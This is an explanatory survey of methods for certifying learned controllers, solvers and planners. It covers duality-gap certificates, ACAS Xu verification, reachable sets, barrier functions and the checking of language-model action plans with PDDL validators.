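Control engineers used nearly the same test six years before Klamkin and colleagues, who describe their 2025 framework as the first of its kind to give worst-case guarantees on cost that the user can set, without prior verification. In *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019) trained one network to imitate a model predictive controller and another to output the dual weights. At every time step, their program checks that the commands satisfy the constraints, the weights are dual feasible and the gap is below a chosen limit. If any check fails, a backup controller takes over. The 2025 framework adds a repair layer, so no plan fails the test for breaking a hard constraint, and its backup is always a solver.

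Zhang and colleagues applied their method to chassis control, which corrects a car's turning, rolling and sideways motion. In training, they minimised the largest gap among the samples instead of the average gap. The gap exceeded the limit in 0.001% of a million random tests.

On a laptop, the networks took 0.029 milliseconds, 62 times faster than the solver Mosek, which took 1.8 milliseconds. On a control unit of the kind used in production cars, the networks took 1.8 milliseconds, while a solver from CVXGEN, a tool that generates fast solvers for small devices, took 18.7. The controller should ideally run 100 times a second, which allows 10 milliseconds per step, so only the networks were fast enough on the existing hardware. In a test-track lane change lasting about 12 seconds, the backup never had to take over and the average optimality gap was 1.1%, but a single lane change is little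 evidence about rare failures.

The backup solver needs 18.7 milliseconds, so it is too slow to step in when the deadline is 10 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting the solver from the networks' answer, which cut its time by up to half in preliminary tests. Even at half the time, it would barely meet the deadline. They also suggest a simpler, cautious controller, which would be fast enough. However, its commands would have no guaranteed limit on cost, and engineers would have to show separately that it is safe.

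### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the problem as stated, which for the car is to plan the next three time steps. A small gap means that the plan is nearly the best one for those steps, but it doesn't prove that the car will remain stable afterwards.

The dispatch experiments use a linear model of the grid that penalises line overloads but does not forbid them, so a plan with a small certified gap can still contain an avoidable overload. The model also only approximates the physics of alternating current on the real grid, a limitation that a conventional solver using the same model would share.

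Conventional solvers also have a tolerance. *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026) notes that Gurobi by default reports a solution as optimal once the relative gap is at most 0.01%. A hybrid solver with a 1% tolerance gives the same kind of guarantee, but 100 times looser.

The most likely mistake in checking a certificate is a wrong sign. *Convex duality contracts for production-grade mathematical optimization* (Vielma, Anderson and Huchette, 2026) reports that solvers differ widely in their conventions for dual solutions. Zhang and colleagues' published general definition of the bound has a minus sign where *Learning Constrained Optimization with Deep Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2024) correctly has a plus. Zhang and colleagues' controller used a separate formula, so the error probably did not affect their results.

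In the two-generator example, reversing the sign on A's limit changes the bound from 1,360 to 2,800 + 1,440 = 4,240. Every sensible plan costs less than this, so its gap would be negative, and a program that only checks whether the gap is below 2% would accept it. A feasible plan can never cost less than a valid bound, so a program should treat a clearly negative gap as an error.

### A gap that training cannot close

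The market argument does not require convexity, so it also gives valid bounds for problems with on/off decisions. For a linear program that has a best plan, some choice of weights gives a bound equal to the lowest achievable cost, a property called strong duality. Most other convex problems also have this property under mild conditions. Problems with on/off decisions may not, in which case even the best weights give a bound below the lowest achievable cost.

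The three-generator grid shows the difference. Generator C costs 20 per MWh and can produce 50 MW, and switching on A, B or C costs 300, 200 or 600. The cheapest plan for 100 MW costs 1,900. The market price that gives the highest bound is 32. At this price, A runs at its limit and costs 1,100, including switching it on. B would lose money, and C would only break even. Buying the other 20 MW at the market price costs 640, so the bound is 1,740.

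Even the best plan would therefore have a certified gap of 9.2%. A hybrid solver with a tolerance of 1% would send this case to the solver every time, however good its networks were, so it would keep the guarantee but lose the speedup.

Dispatch with alternating current has a similar problem. Engineers can get a bound from a convex relaxation, which enlarges the set of allowed plans until it is convex. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck cite an earlier network that outputs dual weights for such a relaxation. The bound is valid for the real problem because the enlarged set still contains every real plan. But if the relaxation's best cost is 3% below the real problem's, no plan can get a certified gap under 3%.

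### Learned bounds for integer programs

Some relaxations give better bounds than others. The simplest one for on/off decisions lets switches take fractional values. Lagrangian relaxation keeps each switch fully on or off and puts prices only on the rules that connect otherwise separate parts of the problem, as the market does with the demand rule. Its best bound is never worse than the fractional bound and is usually better, although both are 1,740 in the three-generator example. But finding good prices can take hundreds of rounds, and each round requires solving every part exactly.

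Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, trained a network to predict the multipliers directly. The network starts from the solution in which switches may take fractional values, and outputs a correction to the multipliers that this solution implies. As before, training maximises the bound. The bound is valid for any multipliers the network outputs, as long as the program solves the separate parts exactly.

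One test problem was to decide which links of a transport network to open and how to route goods through it. Allowing links to be partly open gave bounds that were on average 13% to 22% below the best Lagrangian bound, depending on the data set. The predicted prices reduced this shortfall to between 2% and 5%, and computing each bound took 0.12 to 0.37 seconds. On instances with more shipments than in training, the shortfall rose to between 6.5% and 7.6%. The best Lagrangian bound can itself be below the cost of the best plan, so the certified gap of a real plan could be larger than these figures.

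An engineer who needs a tighter bound can start the usual iterative method from the predicted prices. On the most varied data set, this cut the average time from 34 to 16 seconds at the lowest precision and from 105 to 63 seconds at the highest. *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (2024) uses a similar network to predict prices for constraint programming, another exact search method.

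### Starting a solver from the network's answer

Engineers can also run a solver on every instance and use the network only to choose where it starts, which is called a warm start. If the solver normally proves that its answer is optimal, it still does so from a bad starting point, though it may take longer. The solver always has to run, which is why the reported speedups of 2 to 25 times are far below those of the hybrid solver.

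For non-convex problems, a fast solver often finds only a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves, so a warm start keeps a weaker guarantee. *PILOT* (Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) uses a warm start to plan trajectories for a simulated self-driving car. The original planner has two stages. A slow solver first finds a rough trajectory for a simplified problem, and a faster one then refines it under the full constraints, such as speed limits, road edges and the predicted positions of other vehicles. To speed up planning, *PILOT* replaces the slow stage with a neural network and keeps the refinement.

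Pulver and colleagues trained the network mainly on driving in one simulated town and tested it on 1,000 problems from another. With PILOT, average planning time fell from 0.87 to 0.12 seconds, while the average cost of the trajectories rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. The network alone took about 0.02 seconds, but without the refinement its trajectories broke constraints more often, especially those that describe how a car can physically move.

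PILOT guarantees that a trajectory satisfies the constraints only if the refinement converges. It converged in 96.8% of cases from the network's starting point and 99.2% from the slow solver's. Starting from the assumption that the car keeps its current speed and direction, it converged in 95.3% of cases, so the network's main advantage over this simple guess was computation speed. At a 3% failure rate, a car that replans eight times a second would have a failure about every four seconds if failures were spread evenly, and would need a safe fallback each time. Even when the refinement converges, it supplies no dual bound, so nobody knows how far the trajectory is from the best one.

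### Learned choices inside an exact search

Branch and bound makes many choices that affect its speed but not its answer, such as which decision to split on and which open case to examine next. Demelas and colleagues list several projects that train classifiers to make these choices. The solver still computes the bounds itself, and only those bounds can close a case.

In the three-generator grid, suppose the solver already knows the plan that costs 1,900 and computes its bounds by letting the on/off switches take fractional values. It needs four cases to prove that this plan is the best if it first splits on whether C is on, and six if it first splits on A. A network that chose A would make the proof longer but wouldn't change the answer.

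The guarantee is therefore the same as an ordinary exact solver's, even if the search stops early. But running the network at every split takes time, so its better choices have to shorten the search enough to make up for it.

The guarantee no longer holds if the network can rule out plans. Demelas and colleagues mention a method in which a network fixes some of the decisions and a solver finds the best values for the rest. Suppose the network fixes generator B as off. The solver will then correctly prove that the best remaining plan is A = 80, C = 20, at a cost of 2,100. This proof covers only plans without B, which excludes the plan that costs 1,900. To certify the 2,100 plan for the original problem, the operator would have to compare its cost with a bound that allows B to run. The bound of 1,740 allows this, but it certifies the plan only to within 20.7%.

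## How can learned motion plans and controllers be proved safe?

A dispatch plan can be certified by itself because the next dispatch problem depends mostly on outside conditions. But each command a controller gives changes the state it must respond to next, so small errors can build up.

Suppose a robot has to drive along the centre line of an empty corridor, with walls 2.5 metres away on either side. Two networks each steer it 5 cm too far to the right at every step. The first does not correct for the robot's position, so the robot reaches the wall after 50 steps. The second also halves the robot's distance from the centre line at each step, so the robot settles 10 cm off the line. Both networks have the same error on the centre line, where most training examples would lie, so testing single commands there could not distinguish the safe network from the dangerous one.

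### ACAS Xu: correct advice and near-collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. The networks use the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn ("clear of conflict").

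*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification method on these networks. The method extends simplex, a standard way to solve linear programs. It first finds values that fit the network's linear equations, even if some ReLU units' outputs do not match their inputs. It then repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. Often, only about 10% of a network's 300 units had to be split.

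Reluplex checked ten properties, four on several networks and six on a single network each, which made 171 checks. It proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, it proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Of the counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property and were acceptable behaviour. The other was a real disagreement between a network and the table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs were not completely certain.

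Each property describes one evaluation of one network. A proof that the network outputs a turn command doesn't show that the aircraft will turn soon enough, or that the next command won't reverse the turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They made the task easy for the system: its sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They then worked backwards from the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart:

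1. Divide all the near-collision states into about 1.3 million small sets.
2. For each set, calculate every state one second earlier that could lead into it.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones where they would have given the command that leads there.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active.

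If the backward search runs out of states for every set, no encounter can end in a near-collision. If it gets back to a distance of 18.5 km, it has found an encounter that ends in one. Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, which kept the number of network evaluations finite. A proof therefore covers only the system with rounding, and they replayed each suspected near-collision on the original networks.

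The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The switch came just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

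Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This is faster than an airliner, so the proof covers little of what unmanned aircraft normally do. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second using the original networks. The system they tested was an early prototype. Because they tested the networks but not the table, it is unclear whether the compression caused these faults.

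Simulation would have missed many of them. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for a counterexample falsification and distinguishes it from verification, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

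The rounding also greatly reduced the computing time needed for the analysis. An earlier study of a simpler version of the system, with fixed speeds and smaller networks, took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about one minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. A developer could make such a proof apply in flight by also rounding the inputs on board, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

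### Reachable sets, one step at a time

Most methods work forwards instead. Write s for the machine's state, f(s) for the network's command, w for a disturbance such as wind, and F for the dynamics, the formula that gives the next state. If R₀ is the set of possible starting states, each later reachable set follows from the one before:

Rₖ₊₁ = all states F(s, f(s), w), for every s in Rₖ and every allowed w

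The machine is safe for the steps covered if none of these sets touches an obstacle.

In the corridor example, the network moves the robot halfway back to the centre line at each step, and a disturbance w pushes it by up to 0.1 metres either way. If z is the robot's position relative to the centre line, its next position is z − 0.5z + w. The robot starts within 1 metre of the line. The table compares the true reachable sets with those from interval arithmetic, which bounds the position z and the command −0.5z separately.

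| Step | True reachable set | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.6 m | ±1.6 m |
| 2 | ±0.4 m | ±2.5 m |
| 3 | ±0.3 m | ±3.85 m |

The robot is safe, but the interval bound reaches the walls after two steps. The calculation includes the case where a robot on the far right receives the command meant for one on the far left. Each step also starts from the previous step's bound, so the overestimate grows.

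Boxes cause a similar error when a state has several parts. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) gives the example of two quantities that are always equal and lie between −1 and 1. Their possible values form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around the line is a square. The next step has to allow for every point in the square, including those the machine can never reach.

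Bound propagation reduces both errors because it partly tracks how later states depend on the starting state. In the corridor, where everything is linear, it gives the exact sets. In a real network, each ReLU unit that might be active or inactive adds slack to the bounds. Larger networks add more slack because they have more such units, and longer plans add more because they run through the network more times.

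Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) found in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that larger controllers followed the training examples more closely and had smaller true reachable sets, but the computed sets grew. For a network with about 760 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

Engineers can tighten the reachable sets by bounding many steps in one calculation instead of enclosing the result in a box after each step. They can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces. Both methods take more computation, and the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of state variables.

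### A small controller that follows a large planner's plans

Modern motion planners often have millions of parameters, far too many for this kind of analysis. Some are diffusion models, which start from a random path and gradually remove the noise. Others are vision-language models, which turn a picture and a written instruction into waypoints. Instead of the planner, Nath and colleagues verify a much smaller network that steers the machine along the plan, which they treat as a fixed list of points.

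This tracking controller typically has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Its inputs are the differences between the machine's current state and the next few points of the plan. Training reduces the distance from the plan and penalises commands or states outside their limits. The trained controller can follow different plans without retraining.

Before the machine moves, the method builds a library of safe plans:

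1. The planner proposes a plan, and the program discards it if the plan itself hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. The program joins the controller and the dynamics into one long calculation, usually of 100 steps, and uses bound propagation to compute a reachable set for each step.
3. If every set avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the plan goes into the library. Otherwise, the program discards it.

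When the machine is ready to move, the planner proposes a fresh plan, but the controller follows the most similar plan in the library instead. A larger library reproduces the planner's choices more closely, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Nath and colleagues prove how many draws make the library likely to contain a good match if there are no disturbances. If each draw has a 10% chance of being close enough to the fresh plan, and all such plans can be certified, 30 draws give a 95% chance of a good match.

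Tests of the method used a simulated quadcopter flying in a vertical plane around an obstacle. "Flown directly" means the quadcopter carried out the plan without corrections from the tracking controller.

| Planner | Plans tested | Safe when flown directly | Safe with tracking controller | Certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching (a related technique) | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |

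The last column gives results proved for every starting state in a small set, and it covers only the plans that passed the check. The other columns give test results. The rise from 78.5% to 94.4% is therefore the fairest measure of the controller's own contribution. The rest of the improvement comes from refusing plans that cannot be certified.

When a vision-language model planned for a simulated wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe without the library. Nath and colleagues write in the main text that the tracking controller followed the plans in these trials, but a figure caption describes the plans as carried out naively. In either case, filtering matters far more here because most of the model's plans were dangerous. On a real wheeled robot, the controller followed plans from the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the robot stayed inside the computed sets. The paper describes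 only two tasks on the real robot.

Nath and colleagues also ran a million simulations of a quadcopter following one plan and found seven collisions. The computed reachable set touched the obstacle, so the program would have rejected the plan. They say this contact certifies a possible collision, but a computed reachable set can be larger than the true one, so only the simulated collisions show that the danger was real.

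The largest example was a quadcopter in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. Computing the sets for one five-second flight plan took about 36 minutes, while the planar examples took one to two minutes. These computations are too slow to certify a new plan in flight. If the obstacles change, a program can check the stored sets against their new positions, which took 0.12 seconds in one test, but it can only use plans already in the library.

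The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The dynamics are known.** In some tests, a second network trained on examples of the machine's motion replaced the formula for the dynamics. The proof then covers the real machine only if the network's errors stay within the allowed disturbance.
- **The disturbances have a known limit.** A stronger gust of wind than the limit allows invalidates the proof.
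- **The obstacles are known.** Nothing in the proof checks whether a camera has missed one.
- **Collisions happen only at the time steps.** The sets describe the machine every 0.05 or 0.1 seconds, so an engineer would need an extra margin for the motion in between.

### Spacecraft guidance as a polynomial

Reachable sets describe where a machine can be at a given time. For a spacecraft approaching a target, an engineer may care more about an event, such as its closest approach, which happens at a different time on each trajectory. Evans and Armellin calculate how the outcome at such an event depends on the starting position.

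They insert the trained network into the equations of motion, so the starting state alone determines the whole flight. They then approximate the outcome by a Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of the deviation from a reference start. The polynomial keeps the connection to the starting state throughout the flight and is easy to bound. Suppose the outcome is 3 + 2x − x² for a deviation x between −1 and 1. The last two terms can add or subtract at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the outcome lies between 0 and 6. This bound is valid but loose, since the true range is 0 to 4.

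A Taylor polynomial is accurate only near its reference starting point. If the estimated error is too large, the program splits the region in half and computes a new polynomial for each half. With fourth-order polynomials, halving the range of a single variable reduces the error bound by a factor of 32.

In the first case, a network with five hidden layers of 32 units controls a spacecraft as it approaches a target in orbit. Evans and Armellin set a limit on a combined measure of the remaining distance and speed, equal to a miss of 5 metres at 1 cm per second. The program divided the starting region into 35 parts and rated 30 of them safe, covering 92.2% of the region. The unsafe parts were at the edges.

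The second case is a flight from Earth to Mars that takes about 1,114 days. The limit applied to the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars as it entered the region where the planet's gravity dominates. Evans and Armellin simulated 10,000 optimal flights and set the limit 10% above the highest arrival speed of 296 metres per second. The program needed 478 parts, and a large share of them exceeded the limit. In some directions, even a tiny deviation from the planned start put the spacecraft in an unsafe part. They conclude that the controller is arguably inadequate and may need retraining.

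This result is useful because an average over random flights could have hidden how close the planned start was to the unsafe region. But a "safe" rating is weaker than a proof, because the program only estimates the polynomial's error, by fitting a curve to the sizes of its terms and extrapolating to the next order. Evans and Armellin treat this estimate as an upper bound, but an extrapolation can be too low. The method also requires a smooth network, so they used sine functions instead of ReLU units.

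### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps. To prove a property for all time, control engineers often look for a function of the state that changes in only one direction.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a machine settles at a target. It must meet two conditions throughout some region:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V is lower after each step, unless the machine is already at the target.

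For the corridor robot without disturbances, V = z² works, because halving z reduces V to a quarter. The set of states with V ≤ c is a certified region of attraction if it lies inside the region where both conditions hold. A robot that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise. With disturbances of up to 0.1 metres, V is guaranteed to fall only when the robot is more than 0.2 metres from the line, so the proof guarantees only that the robot converges to within 0.2 metres of the line.

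A barrier function h proves that a machine stays out of danger, whether or not it settles. The function h must be negative in every unsafe state. From every state where h is zero or more, some permitted command must keep h at zero or more after the next step, whatever the disturbance. If the machine starts with h ≥ 0 and always uses such a command, it never enters an unsafe state.

The obvious choice of h can be wrong. Take a car that is d metres from a wall, travels at v metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second each second. The distance d is not a valid barrier function. At 10 metres per second the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so at a distance of 5 metres d is still positive but no command can prevent a crash. A valid function subtracts the stopping distance:

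h = d − v²/8

Full braking leaves h unchanged, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. A car with h ≥ 0 therefore always has a safe command.

### Safety filters and fallback controllers

A safety filter uses a barrier function to check each command from a learned controller. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, so h = 7.5, and the network's command is to hold that speed for one second. The car would then be 10 metres away but need 12.5 metres to stop, giving h = −2.5. The filter rejects this command and applies the closest one that keeps h at zero or more, which is gentle braking at about 0.9 metres per second squared.

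A fallback controller is simpler. If the network's command would make h negative, a separate controller takes over and brakes fully, stopping the car 7.5 metres from the wall. The fallback interferes more, but it doesn't have to find the closest safe command. Both designs have to check the next state, because once h is negative it is too late to stop.

Conventional model predictive control can include a similar safeguard. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a constraint that forces each planned sequence to end in a chosen set of states. In certain types of controller, this constraint provides recursive feasibility, which a network can lose when it copies only the commands.

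The learned controller can be of any size because the filter or fallback supplies the guarantee. But the barrier function and the model of the machine must be right. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 3 metres per second each second, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. At that speed, the original formula gives h = 0 at 12.5 metres from the wall, so a car that starts braking there will hit the wall.

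### When the function is learned

Engineers may not be able to write down a formula for a quadcopter like the one for the car, but they can instead train a network to act as V or h. The training loss penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. A low loss shows that the conditions hold at most of those samples, but the proof requires them to hold at every state in the region.

One exception can be enough to break the proof. The proof for a barrier function relies on h ≥ 0 now implying h ≥ 0 after the next step, and so on. If the machine passes through a state where the condition fails, h ≥ 0 is no longer guaranteed at the next step. The learned function could be positive in an unsafe state, so the filter would let the machine enter it. It could also be positive in a state where no permitted command satisfies the condition, so the filter would have no safe command available. For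 a learned Lyapunov function, a single exception can similarly leave the machine stuck away from its target or let it leave the region. The limits on individual commands still hold, because the filter enforces them directly.

Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function as a filter to override dangerous commands on a simulated wheeled robot following a neural planner's plan. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe, which they attribute to training that enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states. The result shows that a filter built this way can fail often, but it should not be taken as a typical failure rate because it covers one function in one scenario, chosen as a baseline by the developers of a competing method.

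Samples can support a proof if an engineer also knows how fast the quantity being checked can change. Suppose a condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at every point of a grid, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most 1 per metre. The condition then holds everywhere within 10 cm of a grid point. But a grid with ten points along each of ten dimensions has 10 billion points. Neural network verification avoids the grid by proving the condition for whole boxes of states at once.

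### Certified controllers in 2026

Designers can choose a network architecture that guarantees some of the conditions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V whose architecture guarantees that it is positive away from the target, which leaves a verifier fewer conditions to prove. After training, another procedure searches for a larger certified region without changing the networks. In the experiments, these architectures produced larger regions, but the paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

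*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) reports a proof of contraction for a much larger system, a quadrotor with ten state variables. Contraction means that any two trajectories under the same controller get closer together at a guaranteed rate. In the corridor, two robots that start 1 metre apart and meet the same disturbances would be 50 cm apart after one step and 25 cm after two. For a quadrotor, ordinary distance may grow for a while before it shrinks, so a second network learns a different measure of distance that shrinks throughout.

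The verification method computes bounds for a whole box of states and checks only the corners of those bounds, about 1,000 for ten dimensions. Training took less than 10 minutes, excluding compile time, and produced the controller, the distance measure and a verified ten-dimensional region together.

For some kinds of machine, the method also gives a controller that makes the machine converge to any trajectory it can physically follow. This could replace much of the work of certifying one plan at a time. However, machines often can't exactly follow the plans that generative planners produce, so the guarantee would not apply to those plans directly. Contraction also doesn't guarantee that the machine avoids obstacles, so an engineer would still have to show that the planned trajectory stays clear of them, with a margin for the initial error.

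A safety proof may not apply to the real machine if it relies on an inaccurate model. The 2026 verification competition included a stability problem for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the problem's proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would not have to handle trigonometric functions. A tool that solves the problem therefore proves only that the controller stabilises this network. To extend the proof to a real quadrotor, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the network and the machine, and show that the Lyapunov function still decreases when that difference is largest.

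## How can action plans from neural policies and language models be checked?

Proofs about a quadcopter rely on equations that only approximate the machine. Many robots and delivery systems also plan at a higher level, as a list of actions such as "load the package" and "drive to London". Engineers can describe these actions with exact rules, and a program can check a plan by applying the rules to each action in turn.

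In symbolic planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the goal holds at the end. Engineers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). An extension, PDDL3, adds safety rules that a valid plan must obey along the way.

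### Checking a three-step plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that delivers a package to London. Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris, and the rules are:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | truck and package are in the same city | package is in the truck |
| Drive to London | truck is in Paris | truck is in London |
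| Unload | package is in the truck | package is in the truck's city |

A plan validator simulates the plan "load, drive, unload". The package and the truck both start in Paris, so loading is allowed. The truck is still in Paris after loading, so it can drive to London. The package is in the truck, so unloading is allowed and leaves the package in London. This satisfies the goal, so the validator accepts the plan.

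The validator rejects the plan "drive, load, unload" and reports that the precondition of step 2 failed, because the truck is already in London while the package is still in Paris. It also rejects "load, drive", which breaks no precondition but leaves the package in the truck, so the goal is not met.

### A planner nobody has to trust

A validator applies each action once, so it can check a plan with 1,000 steps almost instantly. Finding a plan is much harder. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, and although good planners skip most of them, the problem is NP-hard in general. (Checking is cheap only relative to the plan's length. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes over a billion moves.)

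The check also takes little computation because each action has only one outcome. If each of 20 actions could either succeed or fail, a validator might have to check about a million different sequences of outcomes.

Checking a plan is easier than finding one, which makes an unreliable planner usable. A program can have a language model propose a plan and a validator check it. If the plan fails, the program returns the error to the model and asks for another. As long as the validator works correctly, the program never accepts an invalid plan, however bad the model is.

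Nothing guarantees that the model will ever find a valid plan. If it fails ten times, the user doesn't know whether the problem is impossible or the model isn't good enough. A valid plan may also be inefficient. For example, a plan can be valid even if a truck drives from Paris to London, back to Paris and to London again before unloading, as long as the rules allow the return trip.

### How often are a language model's own plans valid?

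Several studies up to 2024 found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on 360 new problems from eight domains (families of problems with the same actions). The models had no tools, and VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan. A second test replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model could not use the meaning of a word like "drive" to guess what the action does.

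| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and was given 30 minutes per problem. Some of the problems Gemini solved needed plans of over 200 steps, so the claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. However, the language models used far more computing power, and classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

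Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 32% of the problems, and its results varied widely between domains. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Even if a language model solves more problems overall, its user needs a validator, because the model can return a long, plausible plan that fails at, say, step 140, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan.

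### SafeGen-LLM: training with the validator

A validator can also supply the training signal. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on four domains with safety rules written in PDDL3, such as "no block may ever stand on a fragile block". The models first imitated a classical planner's plans that VAL had confirmed. They then generated their own plans and received a reward based on VAL's results.

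The reward depends first on the type of failure. From lowest to highest reward, the types are a wrong format, a broken safety rule, a failed precondition and a missed goal. Their reward ranges do not overlap, so a plan that breaks a safety rule always gets a lower reward than a safe plan that misses the goal.

For the two kinds of violation, the reward rises with the number of steps before the first violation divided by the length of a known solution. If the program divided by the length of the model's own plan instead, the model could get a higher reward by writing shorter plans. For instance, a violation at step 5 would count as 83% progress in a six-step plan but 50% in a ten-step plan.

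The table shows the percentage of valid plans from the model Qwen3-14B. In the last column, a program called SafePilot returned errors to the trained model and let it try again.

| Domain | Before training | After imitation | After reward training | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 2 | 70 | 88 | 94 |
| Ferry | 0 | 86 | 96 | 98 |
| Grippers (moving objects) | 2 | 92 | 98 | 98 |
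| Spanner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With SafePilot, the trained model needed an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model, with the same retries, solved 25% of the problems and none of those in Ferry or Spanner, so retries alone could not make up for a weak model.

Each domain had only 50 test problems, so the improvement from 88% to 94% amounts to three problems. The test problems came from the four domains used in training, so the results do not show whether the model would obey safety rules in a new domain, even though Fan and colleagues describe the results as generalisation across domains.

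### SafeInferCom: checking during the reasoning

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, found that such a model can reach a valid plan and then discard it. On lift-scheduling problems, their largest model gave 32 wrong answers out of 100, and in 27 of those 32 it had already found a valid plan. The models also revised only about a third of their unsafe intermediate plans by the next check.

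SafeInferCom pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. The model writes down the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and VAL checks it. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the plan is valid, the program stops the model and returns this plan.
- If the plan is safe but does not reach the goal, the model continues.
- If the plan breaks a rule, the program adds the error to the model's reasoning and lets it continue.
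- If the same kind of violation appears at three checks in a row, the program tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tested it on 500 problems from five domains, using models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Valid plans, 14B | Valid plans, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Retries after a complete answer | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checks during reasoning | 78.2% | 93.2% |
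| Both | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Combining the methods was also slightly faster for the 32B model, averaging 116 seconds compared with 132 for a single attempt. But a 7B model solved only 19.6% of the problems even with the combined methods.

If the 32B model's attempts were independent, three attempts would have solved 99.5% of the problems. Ordinary retries solved only 92.6%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain problems. Xu and colleagues report that a model can repeat a mistake despite the feedback, for example by trying to move a block that still has another on top.

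Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500 problems, so a user with problems like these has little reason to use a language model. Language models can do better on larger problems. Fan and colleagues chose 96 problems to be hard for classical planners, and GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while Fast Downward solved only 20 within five minutes each. Xu and colleagues also tested household tasks in a simulator that has a validator but no ready-made classical planner. The 32B model's success rate on these tasks rose from 34% to 61% with both methods.

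### Proving a whole policy safe

A fixed list of actions is not enough if actions can fail or have several outcomes. A neural policy instead takes the current state as input and outputs the next action. To prove the policy safe, a verifier must show that following it from any allowed start state can never lead to an unsafe state, whatever the outcomes of its actions.

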